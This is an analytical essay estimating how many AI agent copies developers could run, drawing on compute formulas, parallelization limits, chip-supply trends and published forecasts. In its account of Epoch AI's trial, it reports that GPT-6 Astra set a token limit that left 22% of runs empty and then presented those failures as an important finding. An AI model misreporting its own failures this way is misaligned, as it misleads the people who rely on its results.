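Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AI could do in 2025, so the agents could not take over 7 million people's jobs.

The share of a job's work that AI can do limits how many people it can replace. Suppose that an insurer employs 1,000 people to handle claims, and AI can do the tasks that take up 60% of their time. A hundred instances might do the work of 100 people, and 600 instances the work of 600. Adding more instances would not replace anyone else, because AI can't do the other 40% of the work, such as inspecting a flooded house. The insurer would still need 400 people, who could go on strike.

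The ceiling depends on how much of each job AI can finish to an acceptable standard. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. GPT-5, the model behind the 7 million figure, could do an hour's debugging but met this standard on just 1.7% of the projects.

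The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models automate substantially more of these projects. Even a very high score, though, would leave some doubt about whether AI could take over a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show this. Unlike a freelancer, who gets a written brief, an employee often has to work out what the brief should be and whom to ask about it.

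### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to test models on work closer to real employment by giving them its own staff's tasks. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published that October, describes a larger trial, with tasks that included designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. Graders checked the results against a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

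The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

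The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The benchmarks evidently miss something that matters in this kind of work. The models did better against a lower standard, and two Claude models analysed a data center about as well as a contractor would.

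These results make AI look somewhat weaker than it is. Before the October results came out, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removed every task that a model mastered, the trial would never show a model passing one. The trial also covers one small research organisation, whose work is probably harder to specify than most office work.

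Still, the results are a problem for any estimate that counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's. Hong and colleagues point out that a 65% score is a failed task, since somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose that a report takes a person eight hours to write, and that checking and repairing an AI's draft takes three, so the AI saves five hours. If agents write a million such drafts a day, they save the work of 625,000 people, but only if another 375,000 skilled people repair the drafts. If an employer or a would-be ruler can't find those people, the reports will stay flawed.

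### When more agents don't finish sooner

Even agents that make no mistakes may not get a job done faster in larger numbers. Some steps have to wait for others, because nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run. If the other steps divide perfectly, the time needed is:

time = hours of sequential work + (hours of divisible work ÷ number of agents)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Take a project that would keep one agent busy for 1,000 hours, of which 50 hours, or 5%, must happen in sequence:

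| Agents | Time to finish | Speed-up over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 145 hours | 7 |
| 100 | 60 hours | 17 |
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 50.1 hours | 20 |

The first hundred agents save 940 hours, but the next 9,900 save less than ten more. The project takes at least 50 hours no matter how many agents work on it.

The surplus agents can work on something else. If a company has 10,000 such projects, it can give one agent to each and finish them all in 1,000 hours. The limit matters most when people are waiting for one result, such as a new drug or a better AI model.

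Faster agents can get around part of the limit. An agent that works 50 times as fast finishes the 50 sequential hours in one hour, so a company in a hurry may prefer a few fast agents, served in small batches, to many slow ones. Faster agents don't help if the sequential step is a chemical reaction or a court hearing.

Research has the further difficulty that repeating a discovery adds almost nothing, whereas making a second copy of a car is useful. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do and then combine their results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines this problem. Standard models of economic growth allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they also imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible.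 He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

He proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the means of coordinating them, which he calls parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping production. Software that lets a team of AI agents divide up a project would also count. If a company has a million AI researchers but its tools can coordinate only 10,000 of them, the other 990,000 will mostly repeat one another's work until the tools improve.

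AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New instances can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this when machines take over from people. But instances of one model tend to have the same blind spots. In his example, even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He thinks developers should eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

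The argument matters most for AI research. Better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Many forecasters expect this loop to make progress keep accelerating. In Trammell's model, progress accelerates at the full rate only if the tools for coordinating researchers improve at least as quickly as the number of effective researchers grows. If the tools improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later and less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating.

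Nobody knows which of these is right, because hardly anyone has measured how well AI researchers work in parallel. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work. The answer greatly affects how useful OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would be. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that, but by Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI developers together employ only about 10,000 people. If AI could do their jobs, 7 million AI researchers would outnumber them 700 to one.

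### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, published in September 2026, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. One agent would have needed about 100 years to work that many hours, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 440 years.

All the steps that had to happen in sequence fit into those 88 hours, or 0.01% of the total. If all the agents' work was necessary, the problem could be divided among them extraordinarily well. But a few agents may have found the right approach while the rest spent 88 hours on dead ends.

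Running many agents can help even if they don't divide up the work and nearly all of them reach dead ends. Suppose that each agent works alone and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% with 1,000 agents, 86% with 10,000 and 98% with 20,000. The first several thousand agents are therefore very valuable, and the second 10,000 add much less. The real agents may have cooperated closely, in which case these odds don't apply.

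Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so OpenAI didn't need thousands of mathematicians to read the failed attempts. Agents can also build on a checked result without knowing anything about the agent that produced it. Epoch AI has no comparable way to check whether a chart is clear or a research plan is worth pursuing, so 10,000 attempts at one of its tasks would mostly create more outputs for a person to review.

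### What OpenAI's researchers got from more AI

OpenAI's own researchers are a more ordinary case. The company, which has an interest in showing that its products are useful, reports in *The work now within reach* that they are contributing code faster. But in the figures Naam cites, tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens were the only reason for the extra experiments, each doubling of token use led to roughly 7% more experiments.

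Much of the 124-fold increase in tokens may be rereading, which grows quickly when researchers switch from asking a chatbot questions to running agents with long contexts. The agents' output could have risen far less than 124-fold, so it doesn't follow that almost all of their work was useless.

The number of experiments is also a poor measure of what agents add. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it may occupy many chips for days, and OpenAI's supply of chips is limited. Trammell describes the same obstacle when he notes that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More agents can't shorten that wait. They may help researchers choose better experiments, but a count of experiments wouldn't show that improvement.

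## How many copies could the developer of the first human-level AI run?

The counts so far are for existing models. Forecasters have also tried to estimate how many copies a developer could run of an AI that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Nobody can measure such a model yet, so most of these estimates start with the chips that would train it, because the developer can use the same chips to run the model when training ends.

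### From training to running

During training, a model first predicts each token from the ones before it, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight, just as in inference. The training program then works backwards through the calculation to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more. The totals are:

FLOP for training = 6 × weights × training tokens

FLOP for running = 2 × weights × tokens processed

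If training took T seconds, the chips performed 6 × weights × training tokens ÷ T operations a second. Dividing this by the 2 × weights needed for one token gives the speed at which the same chips could run the model:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ T

The number of weights cancels out because a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation per token to run, but also ten times as many chips to train on the same text in the same time. Lukas Finnveden derives the same formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Since larger models are usually trained on more text, he concludes, as Barak does, that the more computation a model takes to train, the more copies of it the training chips can run.

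Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it, and the formula gives the same answer. Davidson assumed that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens over 115 days, or 9.9 million seconds. Three times 10 trillion, divided by 9.9 million, is about 3 million tokens a second. He counted 10 tokens a second as one copy, which gives about 300,000 copies.

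Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies of GPT-5 assumed ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. OpenAI's actual capacity turned out to be larger. Epoch AI estimates that it could generate 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or 220 million a second, enough for 22 million copies at Davidson's speed of 10 tokens a second.

Davidson's estimate was too low even though GPT-5 did not have the giant training run he expected. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI could run so many copies because it had hundreds of thousands of chips for serving customers, and because GPT-5 needed little computing power to run. It probably uses less than a tenth of the 5 trillion weights per token that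 Davidson's assumptions implied. The size of a final training run is therefore only a rough guide to how many copies a developer can run.

### Why the same chips run a model less efficiently

Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training it, but the formula assumes they are equally efficient at both. Training keeps the processors busy, as prefill does, while decode leaves them waiting for data from memory. Demand also rises and falls during the day, so batches are often too small to keep the processors busy. The compute forecast from AI 2027 assumes that chips reach 30% to 40% of their full speed in training but only about 10% when serving customers. On those figures, Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 falls to between 75,000 and 100,000.

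Developers can make up for much of this. They can run the model with less precise numbers than they trained it with, so that each chip does more operations per second, or train a small model to imitate the large one. They can also choose a smaller model from the start. With a fixed amount of training compute, a model with a tenth of the weights can learn from ten times as much text, and the same chips can then run ten times as many copies. The smaller model may be less capable than the best model that amount of training compute could have produced.

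Post-training changes the formula because the model writes much of its own training material. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, and learning from it takes another 6. The 3 in the formula becomes 4 if the model learns from everything it writes, and falls towards 1 if the developer discards most of what the model writes. A developer that trains mostly this way is already running many copies of the model before training ends.

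The developer may not want to use all its chips to run the model, though, because it will probably want to train a better one. If it rents the chips, it may also have spent its whole budget on training. A lack of money is unlikely to stop it for long, since investors who paid for a speculative training run would probably pay at least as much again to run a model that worked.

A human-level model that took less compute to train would need a smaller training cluster, which could run fewer copies. But Finnveden points out that most of the world's chips would then be outside that cluster and could run the model too. To find a lower limit, he imagines a developer using a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2023 for a year. With 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule at the time, that would produce a model with about 11 trillion weights. The same quarter of the world's chips could run it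 at about 23 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Any smaller model would take less compute to run, so the world could run more copies of it.

This minimum grows with the square root of the amount of compute. With four times as much compute, a developer can train a model with twice as many weights on twice as much text, and the chips can run it at twice the total speed. The world had roughly four times as much AI compute in January 2026 as Finnveden assumed, so his minimum would now be about 45 million tokens a second.

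### Forecasts in the millions and hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate on Cold Takes is much higher. He supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run, a tenth of the central brain-based estimate he drew on. Dividing the training compute by the running speed gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computing power used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

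The result depends heavily on the assumption that training takes 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's projections put the largest training run of 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times less. If a run of that size produced a human-level AI with the same running cost, its developer could run only about 300,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that assuming a later date would make his number larger. By the same reasoning, an earlier date would make it smaller.

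But 10^14 (100 trillion) FLOP/s is a lot for one copy. GPT-5 needs 1 to 6 trillion FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second. If a human-level AI needed as little computing power, the computation used in the 10^27 FLOP run would be enough to run 5 million to 30 million copies for a year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a developer would have enough chips to run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", and would soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. A leading company would then have more than 100,000 times as many AI researchers as it has human ones.

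Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of a token would stay about the same as models improved. Larger models need more calculation per token, but better software had been cancelling that out. When he wrote, GPT-4 cost customers less than GPT-3 had at its release. He also assumed that a person thinks at only 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, OpenAI's 220 million tokens a second in 2025 equalled the output of about 130 million people, which put it past 100 million human-equivalents. Aschenbrenner was right about how much text a developer could soon produce, but GPT-5 couldn't do most of those people's jobs.

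Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast in October 2024 that the chips used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeated this forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and said it matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares such an AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Five million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of 50 million people.

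The largest known AI data center, in New Carlisle, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or about 280,000 of Nvidia's recent chips if each counts as 2.5 H100s. Li's estimates imply that one of these recent chips can run one to four frontier agents, so the site could run between 300,000 and 1.1 million. Running millions would take several sites of this size, or a model that needs less computing power than the best ones of 2026. Anthropic and its rivals could plausibly have either by the end of 2027, but reaching the promised speed on the same chips would be harder.

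### Five methods, from thousands to billions

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* shows how much depends on the method. Its authors apply the usual division to AGI, by which they mean an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. They take the developer's compute from Epoch AI's projections of future training runs and chip supplies. Four of their methods give these results for 2030:

| Method | Main assumption | Copies in 2030 |
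|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training and running costs keep the ratio they had for GPT-3 | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| Flat cost | A token always costs the same to produce | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | One copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chips | The model has 100 times as many weights as GPT-4 | 20 to 225 million |

The fixed-ratio method is the authors' least favourite. It in effect assumes that a model built in 2030 would be trained on no more text than GPT-3 was in 2020. Training takes 6 × weights × training tokens operations and running the model takes 2 × weights operations per token, so the ratio between them is always three times the number of training tokens. GPT-3's ratio was 900 billion because it was trained on 300 billion tokens.

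The flat-cost method has the best record so far. It multiplies OpenAI's estimated output in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, by the projected growth in training runs. For 2025 it gives 7.8 million copies writing 13 tokens a second each, or about 100 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI was about twice that rate. But the method's figure of 6.1 billion copies by 2030 depends on training runs growing to 9,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

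The fifth method allows for an AI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. A model that uses ten tokens where a person would use one has a "capability per token" of 0.1. The essay prints the formula as

compute ÷ (compute per AGI × capability per token)

which is a mistake, since a less capable model would then produce a larger workforce. The tables multiply by capability instead, as they should. With a capability per token of 0.001, one of the chip method's middle estimates falls from 49.5 million copies to 49,500.

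The paper also suggests multiplying its results by three because AIs don't sleep, by two if the developer stops training, and by four because several developers may succeed. Only the first two multipliers apply to a single company.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 bases the number of copies on chip memory rather than training compute. Dean assumes that by 2027 the leading developer has designed its own inference chip, with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory that can deliver 720 terabytes a second. Its model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the copies' KV caches. With contexts of 20,000 tokens, 11 terabytes can hold the caches of 440 copies, so 1,000 chips could run 440,000. To produce one token for every copy, a chip has to read about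 16 terabytes of weights and caches, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

The same chips can run far fewer copies much faster. Dean spreads one stored model over ten chips and uses it to run only ten copies. Each chip then holds a tenth of the weights and reads almost no cache data.

| 1,000 of the imagined chips | Many slow copies | A few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
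| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 20 million | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast costs more than 90% of the total output, which for most work would be a terrible bargain.

Dean expects the developer to choose something in between. It would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year, as better software shrinks the model to 2 trillion weights. His summary instead gives about a million copies at 500 words a second for the end of the year, more than twice the total output of those 600,000 copies.

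These copies would do AI research and use only 6% of the company's compute. Dean expects 35% to go to their experiments by late 2027, because he thinks computing power for experiments will run short long before researchers do. A developer may therefore be able to run many times as many copies as it would choose to.

As of late 2026, several of the forecast's assumptions about money and hardware have held up well. Dean projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated more than 15 million a few weeks later. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million for OpenAI. He assumed the leader's revenue would roughly triple each year, but the leading developers' revenues have recently grown fivefold a year.

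Nvidia's GB200 rack already has about three quarters of the imagined chip's memory and four fifths of its bandwidth, so the chip isn't essential, though the rack surely costs more.

His assumptions about the models have been less accurate. He expected a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and one of about 4 × 10^27 to finish by early 2026, but GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor. He also expected that by early 2027 the best models would use the equivalent of 10 trillion weights for every token. Claude Fable 5, which seems to be about the size of Kimi K3, probably uses far fewer. Smaller models would let the company run more copies than he projected.

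Dean's speeds are also best cases, because he assumes that memory runs at its full advertised rate. Epoch AI's comparison with real machines found about 30% of that rate, which would cut his 45 tokens a second to about 14. However, he also assumes that caches take up 1.25 megabytes per token, compared with 35 kilobytes for Kimi K2.6. Compressed caches would leave room for many more copies or let each copy run faster, so the two errors partly cancel.

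Li's later figures suggest that Dean's estimate of 300,000 copies is about right. Dean allots 400,000 H100-equivalents, or about 160,000 recent Nvidia chips, to running AI researchers in early 2027. At one to four frontier agents per chip, that hardware could run 160,000 to 640,000 agents. Running all 300,000 at 230 tokens a second would probably take more hardware than Dean allots.

The forecast's boldest assumption is about what the copies can do. In Dean's table, the AI of early 2027 programs better than any human, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. In Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, the models still performed worse than the organization's ordinary employees.

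### What if each copy has to think for a very long time?

Most of these forecasts treat a token from the AI as worth about as much as a token of human thought. That may be badly wrong for the first AI that can do expert work. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer, which can take a lot of computing power. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

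If developers first reach human-level work in this way, early copies will be scarce. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, gives a rough calculation for an AI that matches top human experts but costs ten times as much per hour of work:

- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years.
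- A top expert costs $300 an hour, so the same work from the AI costs $3,000. The company can afford 5,000 experts' worth at any moment.
- The AI works about four times as many hours a week as a person, which makes 20,000 human-equivalents.

That is 5,000 times fewer than Aschenbrenner's 100 million, even though Greenblatt assumes the company spends its entire compute budget on running the AI. Twenty thousand top researchers would still outnumber the staff of all the leading AI developers. They could transform AI research but would be too few to replace a country's civil service.

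Davidson had raised the same possibility in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. In his example, the training chips could run a model for 40 million forward passes a second, each producing one token. He conceded that the first AI able to automate AI research might need 1,000 passes to match one second of human work, in which case the chips could match 40,000 people thinking around the clock. He said this was still far more than the few hundred people then advancing the best models at AI companies, and that a later AI would need a few passes to match one second of an expert's thought.

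In his earlier work on the speed of AI progress, Davidson imagines an AI that takes 10^36 FLOP to train and calculates that its developers could run 3 trillion copies. *Counting AGIs* treats this as the top of his range. But Davidson was arguing that developers would probably never have to train so large a model, because long before then they could do the same work by running a smaller one for much longer. He therefore expected the first AI workforce to be smaller than the human one.

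The size of the penalty will depend on the task. On Epoch AI's software tasks, GPT-5 needed at most 33 times as many tokens as a person, well short of 1,000, but those tasks were already within its ability. Work at the edge of a model's ability can take vastly more computation, as it did when OpenAI used 880,000 agent-hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. The first human-level work will by definition be at that edge, so Greenblatt's objection is strongest at the moment these forecasts describe.

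The usual reply, which Greenblatt himself makes, is that the shortage won't last because costs fall quickly once a capability exists. He notes that roughly a year and a half after GPT-4 was trained, GPT-4o mini was about as useful and 100 times cheaper, a twentyfold improvement per year. He concedes that he picked a striking case, but he expects AI researchers to speed up the decline in costs and thinks the shortage might last three months or less.

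For an AI that costs ten times as much as an expert to match the expert's price within three months, costs would have to fall at a rate of 10,000-fold a year, much faster than the historical rate. At twentyfold a year, it would take about nine months, and going from 20,000 human-equivalents to a million on the same budget would take about 16 months. Even at fiftyfold, that increase would take a year. The 10,000-fold rate is possible only if the first 20,000 AI researchers make progress extraordinarily fast. They might, but they would have to share their computing power with the experiments they needed to run.

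During the shortage, the developer might run few copies at the expert level. Greenblatt points out that it could often get more done by giving each copy less time to think and accepting weaker work on more tasks. Finnveden expects something similar before any single copy can match a researcher. Large groups of mediocre copies would divide up a problem, try many solutions and keep the best, and to a user they might look like one very clever AI. If these groups needed 1,000 tokens to match one second of a researcher's thought, Finnveden's minimum of 23 million tokens a second would match the thinking of 23,000 researchers, close to Greenblatt's figure.

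Once expert-level work takes little computing power, the long reasoning that first made it possible could raise a few copies well above expert level. Greenblatt therefore expects a developer with millions of expert-level workers to also have a small number of much more capable ones, each using as much hardware as a large team of the others.

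## How fast is the limit rising?

The length of any shortage of expert-level copies would depend on how quickly the supply of computing power grows and how quickly the computing power each copy needs falls. More chips and better software increase the number of copies that can run at once, while larger models reduce it. Longer reasoning reduces how much each copy gets done in a day. These four factors change at very different rates, and the forecast depends on which of them apply.

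### More chips, and better ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the processing power of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It modeled serving capacity and found nearly the same growth for short and long requests, so it expects the number of instances of any fixed AI model to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped by that type's bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the two chips have different memory, so Epoch AI inferred the mix from news reports and company statements. It puts the total shipped at 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, equivalent to 120,000 to 130,000 GB200 racks, and annual growth at 4.0 to 4.5-fold.

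Newer figures show slower growth in processing power. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 million chips in the first year and sales then grow 2.5-fold annually. The stock grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth, approaching 2.5-fold. The real stock seems to be following a similar path. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and 2.5-fold is now a better guide to the next few years than 3.4-fold.

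Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Li found that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in one year, while raw processing power rose 2.6-fold. Some of that gain probably came from replacing older chips with Blackwell racks, which have more memory and faster links, so it may not recur every year.

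The leading developers' computing power is also growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

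In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

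The decline slows with time. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop in price is a drop in profit, which doesn't give a company any more chips. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, suggests that investors may also be subsidising the low prices by covering the companies' losses.

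Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline of 5 to 10-fold a year across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. In an earlier analysis, they tried to remove the effects of competition and better hardware, and estimated that efficiency alone improves 3 to 10-fold a year. They warn that this estimate is very uncertain, but it is the kind of figure needed to count instances.

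### Why 3.4 and 13 can't be multiplied

Multiplying 3.4 by 13 overstates the yearly growth in the number of instances at a given ability, giving 44-fold, because it counts better chips twice. If Nvidia replaces a chip with one that does twice as much for the same price, the world's processing power rises and the price of an answer falls, but the number of instances only doubles.

We can estimate the growth in instances by multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the growth in spending on chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. If the processing power sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, spending grows about 1.7-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The number of instances then grows about 22-fold (1.7 × 13), half the naive figure.

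Even 22-fold is probably too high. Besides the changes in profit, newer chips may have cut the cost of running agents by much more than 49% a year. Nvidia advertises a cost per token up to ten times lower on its GB300 rack than on its older H200 system. This is a seller's best case, but measuring chips by arithmetic per dollar leaves out memory and communication, which account for much of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3- to 10-fold is therefore safer to combine with the growth of the chip supply.

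### Today's ability and the best model of the day

The price decline applies to work that AI can already do. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explains that any given level of performance rapidly becomes cheaper, while reasoning models keep getting more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them.

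Suppose that the world's chips can run 10 million instances of today's best model, after setting aside what training needs. Three assumptions are enough to project two counts:

- Computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold a year.
- The computing power needed for today's level of ability falls fivefold a year, near the middle of the 3 to 10-fold range.
- The best model needs 2.24 times as much computing power per token each year. Training compute for the best models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If developers increase weights and training text equally, each grows by the square root of five, which is 2.24.

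The formulas are:

instances of today's ability = 10 million × (2.5 × 5)^years

instances of the best model = 10 million × (2.5 ÷ 2.24)^years

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of today's ability | 10 million | 125 million | 1.6 billion | 20 billion |
| Instances of the best model then available | 10 million | 11 million | 12.5 million | 14 million |

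After three years, there could be more than two AI instances with today's level of ability for every person alive. But there could be barely more instances of the best model available then than there were of the best model at the start, because larger models would have used up nearly all the new hardware.

The estimate of 20 billion instances depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain. A threefold gain each year gives about 4 billion, while the naive 44-fold growth would give more than 860 billion. The third year's growth is the most doubtful, because price declines slow as an ability gets older.

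The number of instances of the best model can rise too, as it did when OpenAI went from roughly 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to 22 million of GPT-5. In three years, the 10 million instances would become about 160 million if the best models stopped growing, or nearly 90 million if the models kept growing but agent capacity rose 4.6-fold every year.

Longer reasoning reduces the number of tasks each instance can finish. If each task takes twice as many tokens every year, 14 million instances in three years will finish only as many tasks as 1.75 million do today. Together with the growth in model size, that raises the cost of a task about threefold a year, the low end of the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. The tasks would presumably be harder and the answers better. An 18-fold rise could hardly last, because users would soon refuse to pay for it.

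The difference matters for replacing a workforce. If today's models could do the jobs, hardware would no longer be much of an obstacle within a few years. But if the jobs need a better model, as Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest many do, the number of copies that could run at once could stay in the tens of millions for some time after that model arrives.

### Demand and the shortage of 2026

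The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that the total for all providers has been growing at about the same rate, and that it reached about 5 billion tokens a second in spring 2026, four times Google's number. Most of these were probably input tokens, which take less computing power than output tokens.

To estimate how much demand could grow, Epoch AI looked at the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which included perhaps 1 million output tokens per person per working day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in 2025 nearly half of developers surveyed used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed tokens at these rates, they would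 need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

Nvidia's Blackwell racks could produce about 6 billion tokens a second with requests of 25,000 tokens. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. Demand would then overtake supply in less than five months starting from the high estimate of demand, or in about three years starting from the low one. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely near, if it had not already begun, especially for agents with long contexts.

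There were already signs of a shortage. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. In November, Epoch AI's guide to AI chips still described demand as exceeding supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't continue for long, since it would multiply the value 4,000-fold in a year. But the growth shows how much computing power a small group can use when its employer is paying.

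The evidence on prices is weaker. Epoch AI predicted that scarcity would raise the price of tokens from large models, which had been falling. GPT-4o, for example, cost customers 4 to 6 times less than GPT-4 had at launch. The main subscription prices have mostly stayed the same, and companies have added more expensive plans for heavy users, such as OpenAI's $200 a month plan in addition to its usual $20 one.

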